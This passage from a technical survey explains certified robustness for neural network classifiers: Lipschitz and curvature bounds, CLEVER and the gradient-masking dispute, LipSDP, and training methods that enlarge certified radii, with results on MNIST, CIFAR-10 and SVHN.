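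The local bound is tighter than the global one because some units stay nearly inactive throughout the ball. With the softplus used in the experiments, a unit whose input is −0.5 has slope 0.007. If its input can rise by at most 0.2, its slope stays below 0.05, whereas the global bound has to allow for a slope of 1.

They derived a similar bound for kernel classifiers, which score an input by its similarity to each training example. With a Gaussian kernel, the similarity falls off exponentially with the squared distance. The squared norm of the gradient difference is a sum over pairs of training examples, and they bound each term separately over the ball. The terms reach their extremes at different points, so adding the bounds overestimates the maximum of the sum, as they acknowledge. The bound also takes a lot of computation. MNIST has 60,000 training images and hence 3.6 billion ordered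 pairs, so they computed certificates only for the best setting of each method.

For neural networks, they compared the local certificates with global ones from the layer product. The networks had 1,024 hidden units and classified MNIST digits or images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The table gives the global certificate as a share of the local one, averaged over test images. Dropout switches off random units during training, and weight decay penalises large weights.

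| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Dropout | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Weight decay | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Cross-Lipschitz | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The local certificates were up to about eight times as large as those from global constants. Because this gap appeared with only one hidden layer, Hein and Andriushchenko concluded that global constants would be too coarse for deep networks. Their own method is also hard to extend to deep networks, because it has to consider almost every path through the network separately.

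### Cross-Lipschitz regularisation

The last row of the table refers to a training method from the same paper. It adds a penalty to the usual loss, proportional to the squared norm of ∇f_l − ∇f_m, averaged over all pairs of classes l and m and all training inputs. Minimizing the usual loss already tends to increase the correct class's lead, so training with both terms tends to increase the certificate's numerator and decrease its denominator. Because the penalty applies only at the training inputs, it does not limit the gradient elsewhere, and a certificate still requires a separate bound.

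For kernel classifiers on MNIST, Hein and Andriushchenko report these averages:

| Regularisation | Test error | Change found by an attack | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.23% | 2.39 | 0.037 |
| Standard | 1.48% | 1.91 | 0.058 |
| Cross-Lipschitz | 1.44% | 3.12 | 0.045 |

The attack needed changes 63% larger than with standard regularisation, but the certificates were 22% smaller. The distance to the boundary lies between the values in the last two columns, which differ by factors of 33 to 69. The evidence for greater robustness therefore comes from the attack, and a better attack might find smaller changes.

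Results were clearer for neural networks on MNIST, where the penalty improved both certificates and resistance to the attack at a similar or lower test error. For one image of a "1", the attack needed a change of length 2.6 with the penalty, compared with 1.2 with weight decay and 1.1 with dropout. The image altered under the penalty looked like something between a "1" and an "8", so the new label "8" was arguably correct. On CIFAR-10, the certificates did not improve significantly.

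In a longer version of the paper, Hein and Andriushchenko applied the penalty to a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. The attack then needed changes to the input two to three times as large as under weight decay or dropout. Test performance fell slightly and training took about ten times as long. They had no certificate for a network this deep, so the evidence that the penalty improved robustness comes only from the attack.

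### Training the layer product to be small

The layer product remains the bound that takes the least computation for deep networks, and training can tighten it. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) choose a target radius c. At every training step, they compute an upper bound K on the Lipschitz constant of the network's output vector and add √2·cK to every output except that of the true class before computing the loss. Training therefore treats an image as correctly classified only if its certified distance to the decision boundary is at least c.

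For example, if c = 1 and K = 2, the handicap is 2.83, so an image whose true class leads by 2 counts as trailing by 0.83. Training can reduce the loss by increasing the lead or lowering K. If c is too large, the best solution is a constant function, which is perfectly robust but useless for classification.

The method needs layer constants that are quick to compute and cover the components of modern networks. When a network adds the outputs of two branches, their constants add. When it joins the outputs into one longer vector, the constant is at most the square root of the sum of their squares. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values by a trained factor, also needs a bound. Tsuzuku and colleagues found that batch normalisation cancels the effect of earlier methods that constrain only the weight matrices.

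They estimate the norm of each linear layer by repeatedly applying the layer and its transpose to a random vector, which turns the vector towards the direction that the layer stretches most. One repetition per training step is enough and takes about as much computation as one extra image in the batch. For a certificate, the estimate must not be too low, so they add a bound on its error. With one random starting vector, this bound is guaranteed to hold with a probability of only about 20%, but with 128 the probability of failure is below one in a trillion.

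On a small MNIST network, the median certificate rose from 0.012 with ordinary training to 1.02. Changing one pixel from black to white has length 1, so for more than half of the test images, no change to one pixel can alter the label. The gain is smaller if the attacker can change every pixel by the same amount, because a change of 0.036 to all 784 pixels has length 1.02. A method by Kolter and Wong, designed for this kind of change, certified 0.1 per pixel for more than 94% of the images with the same network architecture. It required much more computation.

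Tsuzuku and colleagues also measured where the looseness comes from. They estimated the true global and local constants by searching for the largest gradients, and used DeepFool to find adversarial examples.

| Source of looseness | Ordinary training | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|
| Layer product instead of the global constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| Global instead of local constant | 1.13 | 1.02 |
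| Local constant instead of the change found by the attack | 1.82 | 1.15 |

Almost all of the looseness in the ordinary network's certificates came from the layer product. Knowing the exact global constant would have made them about 40 times larger, and switching to the local constant would have added only another 13%. The large gains of Hein and Andriushchenko may therefore come more from avoiding the layer product than from looking only near the input. These factors are approximate because they depend on a search that can miss the largest gradient. If it did, the layer product was less loose than it appears in the first row.

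In a larger test, Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a 16-layer residual network on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. The table gives its accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses numerical optimisation to search for a small change that makes the network misclassify an image.

| Training | No attack | Size 0.2 | Size 0.5 | Size 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 98.3% | 72.4% | 21.0% | 2.0% |
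| Parseval network | 98.3% | 71.4% | 17.9% | 0.9% |
| Spectral norm penalty | 98.3% | 73.7% | 20.4% | 1.4% |
| Lipschitz-margin | 96.4% | 86.9% | 55.1% | 17.7% |

The network lost about 2 percentage points of accuracy but withstood the attack much better. The median certified radius on the test images was only about 0.029, while the attack failed on more than half of the images at size 0.5. The certificates were far smaller than the changes the attack needed, although the attack made only one attempt per image and may have missed smaller changes that would have worked. With a modified architecture and c = 0.1, the median certificate exceeded 0.08, but accuracy fell to 86%.

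### Estimating the largest gradient by sampling

Weng and colleagues wanted a robustness score for networks too large for Hein and Andriushchenko's local bounds. Their method, CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), uses the same formula but estimates K_j(R) from random samples.

For each image and rival class, the method draws 1,024 random points in a ball around the image and computes the gradient norm of the pairwise score at each. It does this 500 times, keeping the largest norm each time. The true maximum is probably larger than any of these 500 values, so the method extrapolates. By a theorem of extreme value theory, if the rescaled maximum of many independent draws converges to a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. One of these, the reverse Weibull family, has a finite upper endpoint. Weng and colleagues fit a reverse Weibull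 distribution to the 500 maxima and use its endpoint as the estimate of K_j(R). The score is the smaller of R and the output margin divided by this estimate.

A statistical test failed to reject the reverse Weibull distribution for nearly all images. This is limited support, because the test compares the distribution only with the sampled gradients. If the gradient is very large in a tiny part of the ball, the sample will probably miss that part and the fit will look just as good. The theorem also does not strictly apply to ReLU networks. Their gradients take only finitely many values, so the sampled maximum eventually equals the true one and has no limiting distribution of the kind the theorem describes.

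Weng and colleagues compared the score with the results of attacks on eleven networks, including three large ones for ImageNet. The attacks succeeded on every image, so a valid lower bound could not exceed the size of the change each attack made. The table shows averages for some of the networks when the target was the class with the second-highest output.

| Network | Carlini–Wagner attack | CLEVER score |
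|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.212 | 0.134 |
| MobileNet (ImageNet) | 0.190 | 0.144 |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 0.287 | 0.234 |
| Seven-layer network (CIFAR-10) | 0.188 | 0.123 |
| One hidden layer (MNIST) | 1.128 | 1.383 |
| One hidden layer (CIFAR-10) | 0.262 | 0.599 |

For the ImageNet networks, the scores were generally somewhat below the attack distances, as they should be. For the CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, the average score was more than twice the average attack distance, so it must have been too high for at least some images. On Inception-v3, one of the ImageNet networks, the score exceeded the attack distance for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small in these cases.

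The geometry of high-dimensional balls may explain some of these errors. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, and the sampling radius was 5. The share of the ball's volume within 4.9 of the centre is 0.98 to the power of 3,072, or about 10⁻²⁷, so practically all points drawn uniformly from the ball lie more than 4.9 from the image. Because the boundary is often less than 0.3 away, the sample contains almost no information about gradients between the image and the boundary.

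### The dispute over masked gradients

In 2018, Ian Goodfellow criticised the method in a note titled *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*. Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients are uninformative at most inputs even though its score changes sign nearby. This can happen by accident or as the result of a defence. It was already known to mislead attacks that follow the gradient, and Goodfellow argued that it also misleads CLEVER.

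Suppose a classifier's score on the real line equals 1 up to x = 0.5, drops to −1 over an interval of length 10⁻⁹, and stays there. The boundary is about 0.5 away from x = 0. If we sample 512,000 points between −1 and 1, as many as CLEVER uses, the chance that any of them falls in the short interval is about one in 4,000. If none does, every sampled gradient is zero, the estimate of K is zero, and the CLEVER score equals its cap of 1, which is twice the true distance. The true K is 2 billion, and a certificate based on it would be valid but tiny.

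The CLEVER group responded the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER*. They considered networks that mask gradients by applying a non-differentiable step, such as rounding, to the input first. Their extension replaces this step with a differentiable approximation when computing gradients, a technique attackers had already used against such defences. This works only if the evaluator knows which step to replace, and it does not help if the masking arises inside the trained network, as in the example above.

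Even with the extension, the score is also still an estimate. The largest gradient in a sample is never larger than the true maximum, so dividing the output margin by it gives a radius at least as large as the valid certificate. Extrapolation may correct this error, but the correction isn't guaranteed to be complete. A CLEVER score can help compare networks or provide evidence that an attack is weak, but it can't rule out an adversarial example within the stated radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues likewise say that approximations of the local constant cannot provide certification.

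### What a closer bound costs

Computing K exactly would avoid the looseness of the layer product and the uncertainty of sampling, but Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that this is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, as *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices* (2021) recounts. A ReLU network is linear wherever the same units are active, so K is the largest gradient norm among the combinations of active units that occur for some input. With n hidden units, there are up to 2ⁿ such combinations.

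We can still improve on the layer product at a moderate cost. *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators* (2019) uses the fact that common activation functions are averages of the identity and another function that does not increase distances. For ReLU, this other function is the absolute value, because ReLU(z) = (z + abs(z))/2. A network that applies a matrix W₁, a ReLU and a matrix W₂ is therefore the average of a linear map with constant ‖W₂W₁‖ and a map with constant at most ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖. Hence

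K ≤ (‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖)/2

This bound is never larger than the layer product. For abs(x) as the sum of two ReLU units, W₂W₁ is zero and the bound is 2/2 = 1, which is exact. For the matrices A and B above, it is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, compared with a layer product of 4 and a true constant of 1.

LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), takes account of each unit separately. Consider abs(x) again and move the input by Δ. The input of one unit changes by Δ and that of the other by −Δ. Let p₁ and p₂ be the resulting changes in their outputs. The slope of a ReLU is between 0 and 1, so an output changes in the same direction as its input and by no more. This means that p₁(Δ − p₁) ≥ 0 and p₂(−Δ − p₂) ≥ 0. The score changes by p₁ + p₂, and multiplying out shows that

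(p₁ + p₂)² + 2p₁(Δ − p₁) + 2p₂(−Δ − p₂) = Δ² − (Δ − p₁ + p₂)²

The second and third terms on the left are not negative, and the right-hand side is at most Δ². The score therefore changes by at most Δ in absolute value, which proves K ≤ 1.

The proof works because we multiplied each unit's inequality by a suitable number, here 2. LipSDP searches for the multipliers that give the smallest provable K by solving a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem over matrices that standard software can solve. For the matrices A and B, it finds the exact constant, 1. The computation required rises steeply with network size, because the matrix in the program has a row for every input coordinate and hidden unit. A network with 784 inputs and 1,024 hidden units gives a matrix with 1,808 rows.

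LipSDP doesn't solve the NP-hard problem, because it uses only the range of each unit's slope. If we change the output weights in the example from (1, 1) to (1, −1), the score becomes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, so K = 1. The two units are never active at once, but their slope ranges allow it, and the slope would then be 2. LipSDP therefore returns 2, as does the averaging bound.

### Estimation in 2026

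Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, group current estimation methods into four families. The first propagates bounds on derivatives through the layers, as Hein and Andriushchenko did for one hidden layer. The second accounts for how well the most-stretched directions of successive layers line up, which is the source of error in the example with A and B. The third uses convex relaxations, as LipSDP does, and the fourth uses relaxed integer programs that start from the on–off states of the units. Approximate methods thus still dominate the field, as expected from the hardness result.

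Some published bounds were loose partly because they used Lipschitz constants that were too large. Luo and colleagues found that earlier papers used a constant of 1 for the sigmoid, although the correct value is 1/4. Correcting it makes the layer product 16 times smaller for a network with two hidden sigmoid layers. They also corrected the constant for softmax from 1 to 1/2.

They checked such constants numerically by using gradient ascent to search for the input where the derivative is largest. This is convincing for a single activation function, for which they also have a proof. On a whole network, the same search can stop at a local maximum and return a value below K, so its result, like a CLEVER score, cannot certify anything.

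For an ordinary deep network, the available upper bounds on K therefore remain either loose or slow to compute. Luo and colleagues also describe ways to construct weight matrices with a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, the product of the layers' constants is at most 1 at any depth, so no estimation is needed.

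## Bounds that also use curvature, 2018 to 2024

When the gradient at the input is well below K and changes slowly, the gradient's Lipschitz constant L can certify a larger radius than f/K. L also gives attack guarantees. Both uses require an upper bound on L that holds at every relevant input. In 2018, researchers trained networks to have lower curvature, but without such a bound. Provable bounds followed in 2020 and 2024.

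### Penalising curvature in training

Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, was the most successful defence at the time. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) studied its effect on the curvature of the loss. They fine-tuned an 18-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 on adversarial examples from DeepFool, for 20 passes through the training data. The curvature around test images fell sharply.

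To see how curvature affects robustness, they approximated the loss around an input by a quadratic function. With two classes, the label stays the same as long as the loss is below a threshold, so the threshold minus the loss is a score function f. Let ν ≥ 0 be the strongest downward curvature of f at x, u the direction in which it occurs, and a the size of the gradient's component along u. If the quadratic approximation were exact, the boundary distance would satisfy

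2f/(g + √(g² + 2νf)) ≤ d ≤ 2f/(a + √(a² + 2νf))

The lower bound is the certificate formula for a Lipschitz gradient, with ν in place of L. The upper bound comes from a step along u, where the slope a and the curvature ν both lower the score. The table shows the bounds for f = g = 1 and a = 0.5.

| ν | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

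In the quadratic model, both bounds fall as the curvature grows, because we know the curvature and its direction, so an attacker can exploit it. The attack guarantee based on L rises with L instead, because L only limits the curvature, and a larger L allows the score to flatten as it falls.

The bounds coincide if the gradient is parallel to u. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the ratio a/g averaged 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. The bounds differ by a factor of at most 2.3 at a ratio of 0.43, and at most 1.1 at 0.90. These bounds are not guarantees for the network itself, because the gradient and the Hessian at one input do not determine the score at other inputs.

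An attack that uses a single gradient should also work as well as any other against a low-curvature network. The fine-tuned network behaved this way when attacks could change each pixel value by up to 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. The table gives its accuracy under a one-step attack and under projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several gradient steps and returns to the permitted range after each.

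| Attack | Original network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

These results do not show whether low curvature causes the robustness or merely accompanies it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore designed CURE (curvature regularisation), a training method that penalises curvature without using adversarial examples. The penalty is the squared norm of ∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x), where ℓ is the loss and h is a step size. For each image they used a single direction z, given by the signs of the loss gradient's coordinates, because only a few directions have high curvature and the gradient lies close to the most curved one.

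They fine-tuned two networks with this penalty and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD, which could change each pixel value by up to 8.

| Network | Attack | Normal training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | None | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18 | PGD | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet | None | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet | PGD | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

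CURE achieved most of the robustness of adversarial training, with two gradient computations per step instead of about ten. Masked gradients do not seem to explain the result. On the WideResNet, 100 steps of PGD lowered accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack that uses no gradients was weaker, leaving 44.5%. The experiment supports a causal role for curvature but doesn't isolate it, because the penalty may also change the output margin and the gradient size, which affect the distance to the boundary too.

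### Bounding the Hessian of a network

Singla and Feizi turned curvature into certificates in 2020. They first derived a formula for the Hessian of a network with smooth activation functions. For a score f, it is a sum over all hidden units i:

∇²f = Σ F_i σ″(z_i) b_i b_iᵀ

Here z_i is the input to unit i, σ″ is the second derivative of the activation function, b_i is the gradient of z_i with respect to the network's input x, and F_i is the derivative of the score with respect to the unit's output. Each unit adds curvature to the score only along b_i. It adds a lot when the score depends strongly on the unit's output, z_i changes quickly with x, and the activation function is strongly curved at z_i.

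In a network with one hidden layer, hidden unit i has weight vector b_i and output weight F_i. Both are constant, so only σ″(z_i) varies with x. σ″ lies between about −0.096 and 0.096 for the sigmoid, and between 0 and 0.25 for softplus. Singla and Feizi replace each coefficient F_i σ″(z_i) with its largest possible value to get a matrix P, and with its smallest to get a matrix N. The largest eigenvalue M of P and the smallest eigenvalue m of N bound the curvature of the score at every input.

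For example, let the score be 3 softplus(x₁) − 2 softplus(x₂). The first unit can only curve the score upwards, by at most 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, and the second only downwards, by at most 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. This gives M = 0.75 and m = −0.5, which are the tightest possible bounds. The bounds are loose when the curvatures of different units cancel. The score softplus(x) − softplus(−x) equals x, so it has no curvature, but the method gives M = 0.25 and m = −0.25 because it bounds each unit's curvature independently.

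With more layers, b_i and F_i also vary with x. Singla and Feizi bound b_i using the product of the norms of the layers up to unit i, and F_i using products of the absolute weights in the layers after it. The norm of b_i is squared in the Hessian, so if the product of layer norms is four times too large, the bound on that layer's contribution is at least sixteen times too large. In their measurements, the gap between their curvature bound and the largest curvature found at test images grew with depth.

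### Proving that a boundary point is the nearest

With M and m known, we could insert the larger absolute value into the closed formula for the certificate. Singla and Feizi instead solve an optimisation problem that can yield the exact distance. Finding the boundary point nearest to x means minimising ½‖y − x‖² over all y with f(y) = 0. They replace the constraint with a multiplier η and compute

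D(η) = min over all y of ½‖y − x‖² + ηf(y)

At a boundary point the second term is zero, so D(η) is at most ½d². Any positive D(η) therefore gives a certified radius of √(2D(η)).

The minimum is hard to find for an arbitrary η, because a network's score is neither convex nor concave and a search may stop at a local minimum. But the first term has curvature 1 in every direction, and the second has curvature between ηm and ηM if η is positive. Their sum is convex as long as 1 + ηm ≥ 0. The same argument for negative η gives the full range of multipliers for which the problem is convex:

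−1/M ≤ η ≤ −1/m

Within this range, repeated gradient steps approach the true minimum. Singla and Feizi search over η by bisection, trying up to 30 values and taking up to 20 gradient steps for each.

They then check the score at the minimising point y. If f(y) = 0, then y is on the boundary, so its distance from x is at least d. The second term of D(η) is also zero, which leaves D(η) = ½‖y − x‖². Since D(η) cannot exceed ½d², the distance from x to y is exactly d, and y is a closest boundary point.

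Consider the score (1 − ‖x‖²)/2 inside the unit ball, at an input with ‖x‖ = 0.8. Its curvature is −1 in every direction, so multipliers up to 1 are allowed. The minimising point y = x/(1 − η) reaches the unit sphere at η = 0.2, which gives the exact distance, 0.2. If we knew only that m ≥ −10, the largest allowed multiplier would be 0.1. The minimising point would then lie inside the ball, 0.089 from x, and the test would fail. The dual value D would still certify a distance of √(2D) = 0.170, compared with 0.126 from the closed formula with L = 10. Singla and Feizi define their certificate as the distance from x to y. This equals √(2D) when the test succeeds, but it is smaller when the search stops at the largest multiplier, as in this example, where it is 0.089.

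The example also shows when the test can succeed. At the minimising point, the derivative y − x + η∇f(y) is zero, so a successful test has η = d/‖∇f(y)‖. This multiplier must not exceed −1/m, which requires

d ≤ ‖∇f(y)‖/|m|

The test therefore works for inputs that are close to the boundary relative to the gradient there and the curvature bound. Reducing that bound during training lets the test work at larger distances.

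A similar problem is to find the lowest score within a fixed distance ρ of x. It is convex for multipliers η ≥ −m, and if the solution lies exactly at distance ρ, it is provably the worst change of that size. The same requirement on the gradient and curvature applies, with ρ in place of d.

Singla and Feizi tried both tests on sigmoid networks for MNIST, with and without a training penalty proportional to the curvature bound. The last column of the table is for changes of size 0.5.

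| Layers | Curvature penalty | Test accuracy | Nearest point proved | Worst change proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 98.77% | 2.24% | 5.05% |
| 2 | Yes | 98.30% | 44.17% | 100% |
| 3 | No | 98.52% | 0.12% | 0% |
| 3 | Yes | 97.60% | 22.59% | 100% |
| 4 | No | 98.22% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 4 | Yes | 95.24% | 19.53% | 100% |

These proofs concern only the boundary with the class with the second-highest output, so a nearest point in this table is not always the nearest adversarial example.

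### Certificates with and without the penalty

The penalty affects the size of the certificates even more. Singla and Feizi compared their average certificates on MNIST with those of CROWN, which encloses each activation function between two straight lines and propagates these bounds through the network.

| Layers | Curvature, ordinary training | CROWN, ordinary training | Curvature, with penalty | CROWN, with penalty |
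|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.485 | 0.284 | 0.847 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 0.069 | 0.246 | 1.078 | 0.398 |
| 4 | 0.0045 | 0.195 | 1.053 | 0.406 |

With ordinary training, the curvature certificate shrinks about a hundredfold as depth increases from two to four layers. With the penalty, it is more than twice as large as CROWN's at every depth, and test accuracy falls by at most one percentage point. The penalty reduces the curvature bound directly, so it may favour the certificate that uses this bound.

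Bounding the curvature only near the input helps little once the penalty is used. For two-layer networks, local bounds raised the average certificate from 0.50 to 0.58 with ordinary training, but only from 1.57 to 1.60 with the penalty and training on worst-case changes. For deeper networks, a simple local version gave no significant gain.

Singla and Feizi's full training method combines the penalty with training on the worst-case changes found by their second optimisation problem. They compared it with two methods based on interval bounds, which compute a range for each unit's value over all permitted inputs. The table shows results on MNIST at a radius of 1.58, with the best interval result at each depth.

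| Layers | Curvature: test accuracy | Curvature: certified | Intervals: test accuracy | Intervals: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.68% | 69.79% | 89.49% | 44.96% |
| 3 | 97.43% | 57.78% | 87.77% | 44.74% |
| 4 | 95.60% | 53.19% | 90.17% | 44.66% |

The curvature method does better on both measures, but its advantage shrinks as networks get deeper. Singla and Feizi computed certificates against only the runner-up class, on 150 randomly chosen images that the network classified correctly, unless they state otherwise. A complete certificate takes the minimum over all nine other classes, so the certified percentages may be too high. They left CIFAR-10 out of this comparison because shallow fully connected networks perform poorly on it.

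### Combining slope and curvature layer by layer

Entesari and colleagues (2024) bound L by treating a network as a sequence of functions. Suppose that the first function has slope constant K₁ and curvature constant L₁, and the second has K₂ and L₂. In their terms, the curvature constant is the Lipschitz constant of the derivative. Applying the second function to the output of the first gives a function with a curvature constant of at most

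K₂L₁ + K₁²L₂

By the chain rule, the derivative of the combined function is the product of the two functions' derivatives, so it can change when either of them changes. The first function's derivative changes by at most L₁ per unit of change in x, and multiplying by the second function's derivative scales this by up to K₂, so this part of the change is at most K₂L₁ per unit. The second function's derivative changes by at most L₂ per unit of change in its own input. That input moves up to K₁ times as far as x, and multiplying by the first function's derivative adds another factor of K₁, so this part is at most K₁²L₂ per unit of change in x.

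The function 3x has a gradient bound of 3 and a curvature bound of 0, and for sin x both bounds are 1. The rule gives 1 × 0 + 3² × 1 = 9 for sin(3x) and 3 × 1 + 1² × 0 = 3 for 3 sin x, which are exactly the largest absolute second derivatives of these compositions.

Applying the rule layer by layer bounds the curvature of the whole network. If ten layers each have slope constant 2 and curvature constant 1, the bound is 523,776. If the slope constants are 1, the curvature constants add up, and the bound is 10. Controlling the slopes therefore also makes a network much easier to certify with curvature.

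For one layer that multiplies by a matrix W and applies an activation function, Entesari and colleagues use the curvature constant

(Lipschitz constant of the activation's derivative) × ‖W‖ × (largest norm of a row of W)

The row norm limits how fast any unit's input, and hence its slope, can change. The slope constants of partial networks come from a bound that, much like the averaging bound from 2019, splits each activation function into a linear part and a smaller remainder. This bound is never worse than the layer product.

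Their rule also covers convolutional and residual layers. It requires only that the derivative have a finite Lipschitz constant, not that a second derivative exist everywhere. It therefore applies to the activation function that equals x for positive inputs and eˣ − 1 for negative ones, whose slope is continuous but whose second derivative jumps at zero. On a six-layer MNIST network, their bounds gave larger certified radii than Singla and Feizi's when both were used in the same optimisation method.

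The bound is tighter if the constant is anchored at the input x, so that gradients are compared only with the gradient at x. The actual size of the first function's derivative at x can then replace one of the two factors K₁. The anchored constant is valid in both the certificate and the attack guarantee because their derivations make only comparisons of this kind.

Once L is known, the certificate can be computed with a closed formula from the score and the gradient at the input, without searching over multipliers. The formula is also differentiable, so training can reward larger certificates directly. Training this way takes more computation than penalising a global bound on L, and Entesari and colleagues chose the penalty for their CIFAR-10 networks. They compared the penalty with CRM, which trains for large certificates based on K, and with SLL, which builds layers whose slope constant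 is 1.

| Network and training | No attack | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, CRM | 58.57% | 36.25% | 18.36% | 7.37% |
| Convolutional, curvature | 61.15% | 49.53% | 33.36% | 16.95% |
| Fully connected, CRM | 60.63% | 42.73% | 24.75% | 12.6% |
| Fully connected, curvature | 62.1% | 52.09% | 40.8% | 29.17% |
| SLL | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
| SLL with curvature | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |

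The last three columns show certified accuracy at Euclidean radii of about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. The curvature penalty improved certified accuracy in every comparison, but adding it to SLL lowered accuracy without an attack by 4 percentage points. With ordinary training, the first two networks had zero certified accuracy at all three radii. The convolutional network trained this way reached 79.95% accuracy without an attack, and training it for certification lowered that figure by almost 19 points.

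### How many inputs remain undecided

Entesari and colleagues also computed attack guarantees for a fully connected CIFAR-10 network trained with the curvature penalty. The network classified 56.19% of the 10,000 test images correctly, and 47.16% had a certificate of at least 36/255. The condition g² ≥ 2Lf gave an attack guarantee for 808 images, and for 645 of them the guaranteed change was at most 36/255. The true robust accuracy at this radius is therefore between 47.16% and 56.19 − 6.45 = 49.74%.

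The formulas alone leave only 258 images undecided. PGD reduced accuracy to 48.46%, finding adversarial examples for 773 images, more than the 645 covered by attack guarantees. Combining PGD with the certificates leaves about 130 images undecided. Once L is known, the attack guarantee needs only one gradient per rival class and shows without a search that an adversarial example exists. But it works only if the network is nearly linear around its inputs. Even after training for low curvature, only about one in seven correctly classified images met the condition.

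### When curvature beats the slope bound

The condition for the certificate from L to be at least as large as r = f/K, which is L ≤ 2K(K − g)/f, is easier to interpret in the form

g + Lr/2 ≤ K

The gradient norm starts at g and grows by at most L per unit of distance, so the left-hand side is an upper bound on its average along any line of length r from x. Curvature helps if this average is below K.

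The gain over f/K is also at most a factor of K/g, because the certificate from L is at most f/g.

In practice, the comparison uses computed upper bounds on K and L. For deep networks, the bound on L depends on squared slope bounds, so when the bound on K is loose because it multiplies per-layer bounds, the bound on L is usually looser still. The four-layer network's average curvature certificate of 0.0045 is an example of this effect. Curvature certificates are therefore mainly useful for networks trained or built to have small slope and curvature bounds.

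### Why ReLU networks have no global L

No finite L is valid for a ReLU network, because its gradient jumps. This includes L = 0, even though the Hessian of the score is zero between the jumps. For example, at x = 0 the score 1 − x − 8 ReLU(x − 0.1) has slope −1 and second derivative zero, so setting L = 0 would give a certificate of f/g = 1. But the slope changes to −9 at x = 0.1, so the boundary is only 0.2 away.

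Smoothing the kink in ReLU doesn't avoid the problem. The function softplus(kx)/k approaches ReLU as k grows, but its curvature constant, the largest value of its second derivative, is k/4. With k = 100, the function is within 0.007 of ReLU everywhere and its curvature constant is 25.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues dealt with this by comparing gradients a finite step apart, which captures jumps between the two points but gives no upper bound for other steps. For two-layer ReLU networks, Singla and Feizi replaced the score with a quadratic function that provably never exceeds it. If the quadratic is positive throughout a ball around the input, so is the score, which gives a certificate without a bound on the network's own curvature. For deeper networks, both their method and that of Entesari and colleagues require smooth activation functions.

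### How well the gradient estimates distance

Computing the normalised margin f/g doesn't require a bound on L. *DeepFool* uses it as a first step, moves to the predicted boundary point and repeats the calculation there, typically crossing the boundary after about three steps. The distance from the input to the final point is an upper bound on d, but the method doesn't show how close that bound is to d.

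Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, proved an error bound for a related estimate. They search along the fixed direction of the gradient at x for the first boundary crossing, at distance t. For the score (‖x‖² − 1)/2 at a point 3 units from the centre, f/g is 1.33, but the line leads to the nearest boundary point, so t = d = 2. For other scores the line may miss the nearest point, and t is then larger than d.

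For smooth scores whose gradient doesn't vanish on the boundary, they showed that near the boundary

t/1.461 < d ≤ t

The guaranteed neighbourhood extends about 0.135 β/L from the boundary, where β is the smallest gradient norm and L the largest Hessian norm near the boundary. The proof relies on the gradient at x pointing in nearly the same direction as the gradient at the nearest boundary point, and on the boundary being nearly flat there, so the line through x along its gradient has to cross the boundary.

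If L holds everywhere, the quadratic bounds derived earlier give a stronger result: t is at most 1.16 times d within the same neighbourhood. This follows from combining the attack guarantee, which is an upper bound on t because its proof uses the same line, with the certificate formula, which limits how large the score can be at distance d. The weaker factor 1.461 holds up to a distance of about 0.294 β/L, more than twice the radius of that neighbourhood.

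With either version, t/1.461 is a certificate only if we know that the input lies in the neighbourhood. The neighbourhood's radius depends on the smallest gradient and the largest Hessian near the boundary, which are impractical to compute for a deep network. Brau and colleagues therefore estimated the radius from experiments on four networks. Strong attacks found no adversarial examples closer than the resulting lower bounds, which supports the estimate but doesn't prove it.

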